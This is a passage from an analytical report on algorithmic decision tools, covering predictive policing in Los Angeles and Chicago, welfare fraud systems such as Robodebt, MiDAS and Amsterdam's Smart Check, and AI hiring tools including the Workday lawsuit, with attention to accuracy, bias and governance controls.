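To test whether the forecasts reduced crime, the researchers randomly chose each day whether to give officers in three Los Angeles divisions the software's map or the analyst's. The trials covered 510 days, and the officers did not know there were two kinds of map. On days when they used the software's map, crime was lower when officers spent more time in the boxes marked on it. At average patrol levels, this came to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, or 7.4% less than the estimate without these patrols. The effect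 of the analysts' maps was less than half as large and was not statistically significant.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Officers received one of the two maps at random, but how long they spent in the boxes depended on how much spare time they had. They may have had less spare time on days with a lot of crime, which would produce the same pattern even if the patrols had no effect. The estimated effects for the two maps also differ by less than the standard error of the difference.

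A simpler comparison is between the days randomly assigned the software's map and those assigned the analyst's. Foothill division recorded 346 of the crimes PredPol targeted on its 62 software days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 a day with the software's map and 8.9 with the analyst's. Small effects would be hard to see in these figures, but doubling the accuracy of the forecast did not produce an obvious fall in crime.

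Later evidence has been no more favorable. The R Street Institute cites a 2023 analysis of about 23,600 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, which found that they almost never matched a reported crime. This is less surprising given how few boxes contained a crime even in the developers' trial. The institute also cites a 2024 review that screened 161 studies of place-based prediction and found six that met its strictest standard.

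### Bad forecasts or no plan?

Saunders and colleagues could not tell whether Chicago's forecasting programme failed because the forecasts were poor or because police did nothing useful with them. There is evidence for both explanations.

Only three of Chicago's 405 homicide victims over the following year were on the first list. People on the list had a 0.7% chance of being killed that year, which was far higher than for most residents but still low. Better data might raise that figure, but as with the welfare agency that has few false claims, most of the people flagged would still not do or suffer what was predicted.

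The lack of a plan is just as well documented. Chicago's commanders received a list of names and almost no direction on how to use it. The researchers watched 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders answer for crime in their districts, and in more than two-thirds of them nobody mentioned the list. Most districts just told officers to make contact with the people on it. The Los Angeles trials also left tactics to the officers, who logged an average of 20 minutes for each visit to a box. The department's satellite data for 2019 shows mostly visits of less than a minute. The recording methods differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the later programme was not delivering what the developers had tested.

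The missing plan seems the more basic failure, because how accurate a forecast must be depends on what it is for. A 0.7% risk of being killed may be a good reason to offer someone help, but it would be a terrible reason to arrest them. Saunders and colleagues similarly argue that false positives matter much more when the response is invasive than when it is cheap and harmless.

Focused deterrence is a well-tested response in which police and community groups warn the people at highest risk while offering them services. The R Street Institute reports that most of about two dozen evaluations found clear reductions in violence. Those programmes mostly picked people through local knowledge, however, so they show that a good plan can work without an algorithm, but not that an algorithm would have improved it.

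### The case for prohibition

Some critics think better management of predictive policing is the wrong aim, and Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol began, banned the practice in 2020. These critics argue that police records show where police looked and whom they arrested, not necessarily where crime happened. If a model sends officers to a neighbourhood because of past arrests, they will make more arrests there, and the new arrests will confirm the forecast. In a simulation using drug arrest records from Oakland, California, a PredPol-style algorithm concentrated patrols in mostly Black neighbourhoods that had already been heavily policed.

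None of the five controls corrects the records. Training officers to read a score does not remove the wrongful arrests counted in it. On this view, controls may even make matters worse, because they make a biased tool look respectable and so keep it in use. The lawyers' warning in Los Angeles fits this argument quite well, because it gave the list a form of legal approval for seven years, and many divisions left the warning off the list.

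The usual check for bias, which compares a police list with arrest data, may not detect it. Los Angeles inspectors found that 31% of the active people on the LASER list were Black, compared with 34% of those arrested for serious violent crime. This suggests that the list was no more skewed than the arrests, but it doesn't show whether the arrests themselves were skewed.

From 2011, the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used an algorithm to flag likely offenders, some of them children, and repeatedly sent deputies to their homes, often at night. Former deputies said that the leadership wanted them to pressure people until they moved away or sued. In 2024 the office paid $105,000 to four residents, ended the programme permanently and admitted violating constitutional rights. The programme was therefore both unlawful and badly governed. A use policy would not have helped, because the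 people who would have written it wanted the harassment.

Defenders of prediction reply that the harm comes from what police do with a forecast. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), Renée Cummings said that risks are low if a forecast leads to better street lighting and high if it leads to harassment or unconstitutional searches. Elizabeth Joh argued that predictive policing should be compared with traditional policing, which relies heavily on officers' judgement. After Chicago ended its list, officers still decided whom to watch, but without a score or a record that an inspector could examine later.

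Andrew Ferguson argued at the workshop that an unbiased tool would leave out data on minor disorder and on crimes that police discover themselves, such as drug offences. PredPol in Los Angeles used burglary and vehicle crime, which victims usually report, so the Oakland simulation does not describe it well. A 2018 study of the Los Angeles trials found no significant difference in the proportion of minority people arrested when patrols followed the software. But the study compared the software with maps that analysts drew from the same police records, so it could not detect a bias that both shared.

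The reply is persuasive for forecasts about places that use crimes reported by victims, but much less so for lists of people. Both Chicago and Los Angeles built their lists from arrests and other police contacts, then used the lists to direct more police contact. Without that data, there would be very little to score. For such lists, a ban seems more realistic than controls that the department has to enforce against itself.

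EU law makes a similar distinction. Since February 2025 the AI Act has prohibited tools that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover forecasts about places, or tools that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts.

The ban would clearly not have covered PredPol, and it might not have covered LASER either, since a score that an analyst adds up may not count as AI. Its application to Chicago's list is the most doubtful. The list scored people mainly on their records, but it predicted victims as well as offenders, and the department described the score as one of several factors behind its visits. As with the data protection rule on automated decisions, much depends on the meaning of "solely".

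### Where prediction is used now

Few American police departments still buy a product called predictive policing. In slides for a National Academies workshop, RAND put the operational presence of person-based prediction at "near zero". Forecasts about places are still sold as part of larger products. For example, SoundThinking, a police technology company, took over the clients of PredPol's successor, Geolitica, and now includes prediction in a wider package. Speakers at the workshop expected more of this bundling, under new names that make the tools harder for police leaders and the public to recognise.

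Britain has more recent examples of scoring people. *Police use of AI* (Cardoso, 2026), written for the campaign group Liberty, reports that Bristol City Council and Avon and Somerset Police put data on more than 90% of the city's population into a database used to build predictive models. The data included mental health records and free school meals, and the models gave risk scores to adults and children. The authorities shut down two of the models after years of use because they found the scores inaccurate or unfit for operational use. The police said they had an ethics group to review such systems. According to a 2023 records request, the group had never met because no model had raised potential ethical issues, though nobody appears to have had the job of looking for them.

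Chicago and Los Angeles are the best-documented examples, but they may not be typical. The Los Angeles review followed public complaints, and a department that used a similar tool without drawing complaints, whether it used the tool well or badly, would have no such report. Neither city ran the same tool both with and without controls, so any judgement about what the controls would have prevented is inferred from the kind of error that occurred.

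The harm from LASER is also poorly recorded. For about half the entries in the programme's database, inspectors could not tell whether LASER had prompted the police action. Among 637 people on the programme's list, they found one complaint that seemed to result from being listed. But four of the eight divisions they visited never sent letters telling people they were on the list.

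## Case histories of welfare algorithms

Welfare agencies usually leave a clearer record of harm than police forces do, because they know whose payments they stopped and who they demanded money from. However, several of the best-known schemes were unlawful, including Australia's Robodebt, the Dutch SyRI system and the profiling behind the Dutch childcare benefits affair. No court finally decided whether Michigan's MiDAS system or Rotterdam's fraud model broke the law, so those cases are contested. Britain's child benefit suspensions in 2025 and Amsterdam's Smart Check appear to have been lawful, so they are the most relevant to what an organisation still has to get right after it has settled the legal question.

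### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported with the tax office's records of their pay, going back to 2010–11. If the two did not match and the person did not explain the difference, the department spread the recorded pay evenly over the period it covered, often a full year, and calculated a debt from the result using simple arithmetic, without machine learning.

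The arithmetic was wrong because entitlement depended on a person's income in each fortnight. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Her pay for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

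| While she was on the benefit | Using her actual income | Using her averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Entitlement per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Entitlement over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |
| Apparent debt | $0 | $5,850 |

She owes nothing, but averaging produces a debt of 90% of what she received. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and many people claim unemployment benefit because their earnings have stopped. Averaging can also miss real overpayments. Someone who earns $200 every second fortnight and reports none of it receives $50 too much each time. Their average income is $100 a fortnight, which is within the allowance, so no debt appears.

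The government recovered more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*. That is roughly $1,900 each on average.

Some officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. According to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, a Human Services paper of June 2014 set out the idea without identifying the law as an obstacle. The Department of Social Services took its own legal advice and learned in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". There is no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time.

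Later warnings did not stop the scheme either. The tribunal that reviews government decisions rejected averaging in many individual cases (Community Legal Centres Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*). In 2017 the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt but left its legality out of his report, giving it what the later public inquiry called a "veneer of legitimacy" (The Canberra Times, *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*). That September, lawyers at Social Services sought advice that would justify averaging, although people were already questioning whether it was lawful (Neilson, 2023, *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*). The government gave up debts based solely on averaging in November 2019, five years after the first legal advice.

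The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found in July 2023 that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. In her preface, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal foundation. Extracts published by Self-Employed Australia show that she also criticised the penalties, because officials had assumed that anyone with an averaged debt had failed to report income, when a penalty required strong evidence of that failure.

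The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) investigated six people the inquiry had referred to it. It found that Serena Wilson, a former deputy secretary at Social Services, had engaged in corrupt conduct by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017, but said it lacked the admissible evidence for criminal charges against her. It cleared the former minister Scott Morrison of corruption.

Of the missing controls, the lack of an effective way to correct errors did the most damage. People had to disprove debts with payslips that could be more than five years old, although the department was responsible for proving that they owed the money. When someone won at the tribunal, only that person's debt was cancelled, and the department kept using the same method on everyone else. A named official with the power to stop the scheme might have ended it sooner, but only if they had been willing to act on the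 legal advice.

### SyRI and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined records from several Dutch government bodies to identify possible welfare fraud. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that although SyRI had its own legislation, the District Court of The Hague found in 2020 that the system breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

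The court did not reject the use of algorithms against fraud. According to the responsible minister's summary of the ruling for parliament (Bouchallikh, Bromet and Knops (2021)), the court found that the government had not disclosed which facts could raise a person's risk, how the model worked or how it had been validated. People could not check whether officials had handled their data properly, and nobody independent oversaw the system as a whole. It was also unclear whether the government had dealt with the risk of discrimination. Most of these failings concern monitoring and correction. As in *Bridges*, the court treated missing controls as a reason the interference with privacy was unlawful.

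In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over it in 2021, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The tax authority chose whom to investigate using a model that learned from past cases. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the model flagged people without Dutch nationality more often, with no meaningful human oversight. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory.

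It is unclear how much of the harm came from the model, according to Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom that has investigated welfare algorithms across Europe. The Dutch tax authority also reclaimed whole years of benefit over small mistakes, and judges upheld that practice until 2019. A better model would have sent fewer innocent parents into this process, but the process would have been just as harsh.

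### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. Until August 2015, the software could find a person guilty of fraud without employee review. It also reviewed claims from as early as 2007, Government Technology reports.

People whom Michigan's MiDAS system had accused of unemployment fraud described the process in the federal lawsuit *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). At that stage of the case, the appeal judges had to assume that their account was true.

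1. The software compared what a claimant had reported with wages reported by employers. Employers reported wages for each quarter, and the software spread them evenly over the weeks, making the same mistake as Robodebt over a shorter period.
2. If the figures differed, it sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used because their benefits had ended.
3. If the person did not answer within ten days, the software recorded fraud. Some answers had the same effect.
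4. The agency demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times their value, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

Under these rules, someone who had never seen the questionnaire looked the same as someone who had no defence.

Published error rates for MiDAS vary because they cover different groups of cases. The system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and a state review of some of them found that 93% were wrong (Michigan Public's *State review* (2016)). The agency admitted falsely accusing about 20,000 people in cases that no employee had handled. Together, the 93% and the 20,000 suggest that the review covered about 21,500 cases and that the 93% applies only to the fully automated findings.

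Employees had some involvement in another 28,000 or so cases. Government Technology describes the error rate in those cases as lower but still significant. Bridge Michigan puts the total number of people wrongly flagged at 40,000. If both counts are right, about 20,000 of them were in this second group, which would be an error rate of roughly 70%, so employee involvement did not protect people very well.

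Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8% of appeals confirmed fraud, which gives a third figure of 92%. Innocent people are probably more likely to appeal, so this figure is a poor guide to the cases that were not appealed. It also leaves out people who never had a fair chance to appeal. The state's auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given the accused adequate notice, so many missed the deadline.

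The agency kept the system running even though its fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year, a strong signal that something was wrong. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that in the autumn of 2015 the agency said employees would start double-checking the software's findings.

Michigan agreed to broad reforms in 2017. Former claimants also sued for damages, and in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) the Michigan Supreme Court let them pursue their claim that the state had taken their property without due process. The state settled for $20 million later that year, before any court had made a final ruling on that claim. The people affected waited nearly nine years for the settlement, according to the University of Michigan (2024).

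The constitution already required fair notice and a chance to answer, so MiDAS may well have been illegal. The most damaging gap was the lack of a limit on what the agency could do with a mismatch in earnings records. A rule requiring an employee to establish a person's actual weekly earnings and find evidence of lying before the agency recorded fraud would probably have prevented most of the 20,000 false findings. Poor notice made those errors last longer, because people learned of the accusation only when the agency began taking their money.

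### Britain's child benefit suspensions

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants must normally live in the UK, but many do not tell HMRC when they move abroad. In 2025 HMRC used travel records to look for them. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, examined what happened in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

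The legal basis was the Digital Economy Act, which permits public bodies to share data to fight fraud and requires them to start with a pilot. In 2024 HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office returned those whose airline records suggested an absence of 12 weeks or more. Experienced staff then checked HMRC's payroll records and removed anyone who seemed to have kept working in the UK. HMRC suspended payments to the rest as soon as it opened an enquiry, and asked them to prove that they lived in the country.

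HMRC changed its process between the pilot and the full rollout. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, so it used temporary staff and decided the payroll check was too complicated for them to do at the start. It also wrote a much longer form for people who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun that the travel data now went back five years.

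| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, August–October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Period the travel data covered | 12 months | 5 years |
| Payroll check | Before any suspension | Added after complaints |
| Longest form | 5 pages, 14 questions | 14 pages, 73 questions |
| Claimants suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Of whom still eligible | 1,411 (39%) | About 14,400 (61%) |

Before the first rollout, HMRC checked the matches and removed claimants who had died, had stopped receiving the benefit, were already under investigation, or were working abroad for the government. These checks removed only 5% of the 40,537 matches.

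The remaining matches included many people who had never left for long. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so the records could include people who had cancelled a trip. HMRC had no ferry or train data, so it could not see that someone who flew out had returned by sea. People in Northern Ireland who came home through Dublin and crossed the land border also seemed never to have returned. Of the 826 Northern Irish claimants in the exercise, 744 were eligible. The search covered five years of travel, so it flagged parents who had been abroad before their child was born.

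As complaints grew, HMRC said it was "confident that the majority have been suspended correctly" (Revenuebenefits' *HMRC child benefit checks*). HMRC's chief executive later told MPs that by 27 July 2026 HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 claimants as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible, with about 100 cases still open (Marks, 2026).

Even the 39% figure for ineligible claimants may be too high, because HMRC ends the payments of people who do not reply to its letters. It had classed about 1,000 claimants as ineligible by December but 9,600 by February, after the deadlines for evidence had passed. Some who never replied may have been eligible but missed the letter or gave up. The total fell to 9,300 by July as claimants asked HMRC to reconsider. The exercise's estimated saving of £60 million depends on the same classification.

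HMRC appears to have acted within the law. It had a statutory power to use the data, and it told the auditors that child benefit legislation lets it act when someone's eligibility is in question. Staff, not software, made each decision to suspend or end a payment. No court appears to have ruled against the exercise. But a cross-government board reviewed the data sharing only for legality, data protection and safeguards for the data, and did not oversee what HMRC would do to the people the data identified.

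HMRC staff agreed the changes to the payroll check and the form at a workshop in May 2025, and HMRC did not tell the board before final approval in July. No single senior official was responsible for the exercise, and HMRC did not formally assess the risks of the changes. Its earlier equality assessment had predicted only a small administrative burden for eligible claimants. HMRC measured ineligible claims and money saved, but it had no targets for how it treated claimants and could not tell the auditors how long it took, on average, to restore a payment.

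The auditors emphasise the loss of the payroll check. When HMRC ran a simplified version in late October and November, it restored 5,327 payments automatically. Had it run the same check before suspending payments, those people would have kept their money, but about 9,000 other eligible claimants would still have lost theirs. Suspending payments before making enquiries did the most damage. The pilot had already shown this problem, with 1,411 eligible claimants losing payments, but HMRC focused on the high share of ineligible claims and took it as support for immediate suspension.

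HMRC can fairly argue that making every family reconfirm its eligibility would have burdened far more people. It also corrected its errors much faster than the other agencies. Within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble, it had stopped opening cases and let people confirm their eligibility by telephone. By mid-November it had settled about three-quarters of the eligible cases and backdated the payments. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation. HMRC cites that low figure as a sign that claimants' experience was not too bad, but people had to show financial loss or distress to be compensated.

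Since March 2026 HMRC has given claimants at least a month to reply before it suspends anything, and has restored the payroll check. By late July it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding the claimant ineligible in almost half of the closed cases. That proportion may well rise, because in the first rollout HMRC mostly settled eligible cases first. Many of the people it contacts are still eligible, as expected from the welfare example with few false claims, but for most of them a wrong match now means some paperwork instead of several weeks' lost income.

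### Rotterdam's fraud model

Rotterdam and Amsterdam both built models to decide which welfare cases to investigate. Rotterdam used its model from 2017 to 2021, with few checks on how it worked. Amsterdam applied nearly every control that experts recommend, and abandoned its model after a pilot of a few months.

Rotterdam, which has about 30,000 welfare recipients, worked with the consulting firm Accenture to train a model on past investigations. Officials had labelled each investigation as fraud or no fraud, and the fraud label included honest mistakes. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. It calculated a score from 0 to 1 using 500 decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions that corrected errors left by earlier trees. Each year the city investigated the roughly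 1,000 people with the highest scores. Investigators could ask for bank statements or visit homes, and a small error could lead to a large repayment demand or the loss of benefits.

The city's own tests found the model only 50% better than choosing people at random. If random checks found a problem in 10 out of 100 cases, checks on people the model chose would find a problem in 15, and the city would investigate the other 85 people without finding one.

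It was unclear whether Rotterdam's welfare model was lawful. Dutch law gives authorities wide freedom to profile welfare recipients, but the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people by language to be indirect discrimination. No court appears to have ruled on the model. In 2021 a government minister, passing on the city's account, told parliament that its inputs included no protected characteristics "such as nationality". Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and found that gender was an input. In its tests, the model gave higher scores to women, parents, young people and people with poor Dutch.

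Rotterdam's programmers had written code to test whether the model selected some groups too often, but the staff handbook did not mention it and nobody ran it. *Gekleurde technologie*, a report by the city's audit office (Rekenkamer Rotterdam), found that no one had overall responsibility for the city's algorithms and that the city did not evaluate whether they worked better than older methods. People called in for a review could not properly see what part the algorithm had played, so they could hardly challenge it. Members of parliament complained that the city was still calling the project a pilot after four years.

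Rotterdam put the model on hold in 2021, after its own assessments found bias that it could not remove. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that the city could have identified the biases before it started by examining the model's input categories closely. Their argument is persuasive for inputs such as gender and language. Running the unused test would have been an easy way to check for bias.

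### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began work on Smart Check in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer welfare applicants and find more real errors. A caseworker normally decides which new applications look suspicious enough to investigate. Smart Check was meant to make that first selection by scoring each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits. The city chose a type of model that lets staff see how each fact affects the score. It left out gender and nationality, and tried to leave out facts that could stand in for them.

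The written rules for *Researchworthiness*, a welfare algorithm listed in the Dutch Algorithm Register, covered all five controls. Its register entry describes impact assessments, training, and work instructions to guard against automation bias. One employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the decision. An elected official could end the project.

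The city also had to decide what counted as fair. Lighthouse Reports calculated several fairness measures for the original model, using figures the city supplied.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

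Three of the four measures make the model look worse for non-Dutch applicants, but a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. No adjustment could equalise everything. For any group,

W = F × E

where W is the share of the whole group that the model wrongly flags, F the share it flags, and E the share of those flags that are wrong. If two groups have the same W but different F, they must have different E. The city could make W and E both equal only by flagging the groups at the same rate, and its investigators had judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data to need investigation, against 47% of the Dutch. Those judgements might themselves have been biased.

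Amsterdam chose to equalise the burden of needless investigations across groups. In a test on past applications, which did not affect the applicants, the first model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with Western nationality. The data scientists then reweighted the training data, giving non-Western applicants less weight among past cases that had deserved investigation and more weight among those that had not. The gap in wrongful flags then almost disappeared.

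The city consulted widely, but the Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, advised it in March 2022 to stop, even after persuading it to remove age from the model. The council reasoned that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data was disproportionate, but the city went ahead.

In the 2023 pilot, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications and flagged more people than the city had intended. The bias also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Chance could explain some of this because the sample is small. If, for example, the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, the difference would be only about 1.4 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a real gap.

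Sources also disagree about whether the model was more accurate than caseworkers. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, says the model appeared to perform better and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that it was hardly better at picking out applications that deserved investigation, and mostly led to more investigations. Neither conclusion is very secure because, according to Lighthouse, Smart Check had replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so the city had no simultaneous comparison.

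Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the Smart Check project in November 2023 because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Monitoring had revealed the problem within months, while Rotterdam's model ran for about four years. Groot Wassink also had the authority to stop the tool and the results of a test it had failed.

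The controls could not make the tool work or settle whether the city should score applicants at all. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought it had followed every recommendation for responsible AI and still gone ahead with "fundamentally a bad idea". Some of the staff wanted another year of testing. That might have solved the technical problems, but it would not have answered the Participation Council's political objection.

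When Amsterdam stopped using the model, it went back to relying on caseworkers, who had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others in the city's tests. The city had measured that bias only because it needed something to compare the model with. It then promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by mid-2025 had postponed it several times.

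## Case histories of hiring tools

Mistakes are harder to count in hiring than in welfare, because employers rarely find out which rejected applicants could have done the job, and applicants rarely learn why they were rejected. Evidence of harm from hiring tools is therefore thin. Most of it comes from lawsuits, one leak to the press and a set of audits by the British data protection regulator.

### How a ranking becomes a rejection

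Software can act at several points in hiring. Before anyone applies, advertising platforms choose which users see a job advert, and sourcing tools search databases of profiles for people who might suit a vacancy. Applicants then answer screening questions on matters such as the right to work, and one wrong answer can end an application. Ranking tools compare each CV with the job description and sort the applicants by score. Later, software may score tests and recorded interviews, or conduct the interview itself.

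A ranking tool can determine most outcomes without rejecting anybody. Suppose 500 people apply for a job and the recruiter has time to read only the top 50 applications on the list. The other 450 people fail because nobody reads their applications. If 100 of the 500 could do the job well, a random order would put about 10 of them in the top 50. A tool twice as good as chance would put about 20 there, which is plenty for one vacancy, but the applications of the other 80 would still go unread. The recruiter would notice weak candidates whom the tool ranked too high, but not strong ones it ranked too low.

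How far down the list recruiters read also affects a tool's results for different groups. Under the four-fifths rule, a common rough test for discrimination, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose a tool's scores follow bell curves of the same shape for men and women, but the women's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower.

| Share of men whose applications recruiters read | Share of women | Women's rate as a proportion of men's |
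|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% | 0.84 |
| 20% | 15% | 0.74 |
| 10% | 7% | 0.69 |
| 2% | 1.2% | 0.61 |

The tool passes the rule at an employer that reads half the list and fails at one that reads only the top tenth. A vendor can test the scores before selling the tool, but the result depends on how far down the list each employer reads, which often depends on how much time it has.

### Amazon and iTutorGroup

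Amazon began building a model in 2014 that gave job applicants one to five stars, according to a Reuters report of October 2018 based on interviews with people who knew the project. The company trained it on CVs it had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the model was marking women down for technical jobs. It penalised CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and downgraded graduates of two all-women's colleges. Engineers removed those effects but could not rule out others. The model also often recommended unqualified people. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

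Reuters' sources said Amazon's recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. If they had followed its scores, the company would probably have broken US discrimination law, though no court or regulator ruled on this. As in Amsterdam, somebody tested the model and somebody had the authority to end it. The public learned of the model only because insiders talked to a reporter, and applicants whose CVs went through it had no way to know.

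iTutorGroup, which hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China, was accused of something much cruder. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, alleged that in 2020 the company set its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. It counted more than 200 qualified people rejected in this way. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing and settled in August 2023 for $365,000, or at most about $1,800 for each of them.

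Federal law forbids employers to reject people aged 40 or over because of their age, so the alleged filter would have been plainly unlawful, and obeying the law would have prevented the harm. The filter came to light when a rejected applicant reapplied with a more recent date of birth and otherwise identical details, and was offered an interview. This test can expose a fixed rule about one fact, but it would reveal much less about a tool that weighs hundreds of details in a CV against those of everyone else who applied.

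### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday sells personnel software, including tools that help recruiters sort applicants, to more than 11,500 organisations. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, according to *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips. He applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday systems and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

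Mobley's case against Workday depends on the idea that a vendor can be an employer's agent. He does not allege that Workday was his employer, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) points out. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California allowed the claim to proceed on the agent theory. She reasoned that employers had allegedly handed Workday part of their traditional job of rejecting candidates, and that its software did more than apply criteria the employers had set.

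In May 2025 the judge let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim, a preliminary step with a low bar. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), the court found that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a unified policy, the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". More than 15,000 people have since joined.

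In January 2026 Workday tried to narrow the case by arguing, as two federal appeals courts had held, that federal age law does not protect job applicants against practices that are neutral on their face but disproportionately harm older people, HR Dive reported. Judge Lin let the age claim proceed. She also refused to remove the claims under California law because Workday is headquartered there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

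On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that the software scored the great majority of the people who joined. The judge is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

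Workday's point about configuration is strong. If one employer reads only the top tenth of a ranked list and another ignores the ranking, the same feature has different effects, and a single verdict on it could be wrong for both. But if judges must examine the vendor's role job by job, someone rejected for 100 jobs would need 100 separate inquiries. Few people would start even one, since they might not have got the job anyway.

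In the case, Workday says the data it handed over contained no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. An employer can avoid one kind of discrimination by not asking applicants their age, but it then cannot check whether its software is screening out older people.

### The British audits

Between August 2023 and May 2024, Britain's ICO audited companies that make or supply AI recruitment tools, with the companies' consent. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) lists 296 recommendations. The companies fully accepted 97% of them and partly accepted the rest. The audits did not cover generative AI, tools that read emotions from video, or the employers that use recruitment tools.

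Some of what the ICO found was probably unlawful. Several vendors guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, without a proper legal basis and without telling them. Some tools let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics. One company's privacy notice said it kept profiles for a year, but it restarted that period whenever it updated a profile, so it kept most of its database indefinitely.

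The vendors often made these guesses to check for bias, but the ICO considered them too inaccurate for that purpose. Suppose a tool passes 50% of 800 white applicants and 35% of 200 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule. If the vendor guesses ethnicity from names and puts 100 of the Black applicants in the white group and 100 of the white applicants in the Black group, the measured pass rates become about 48% and 42.5%. The ratio is now 0.88, and the vendor reports that its tool meets the rule.

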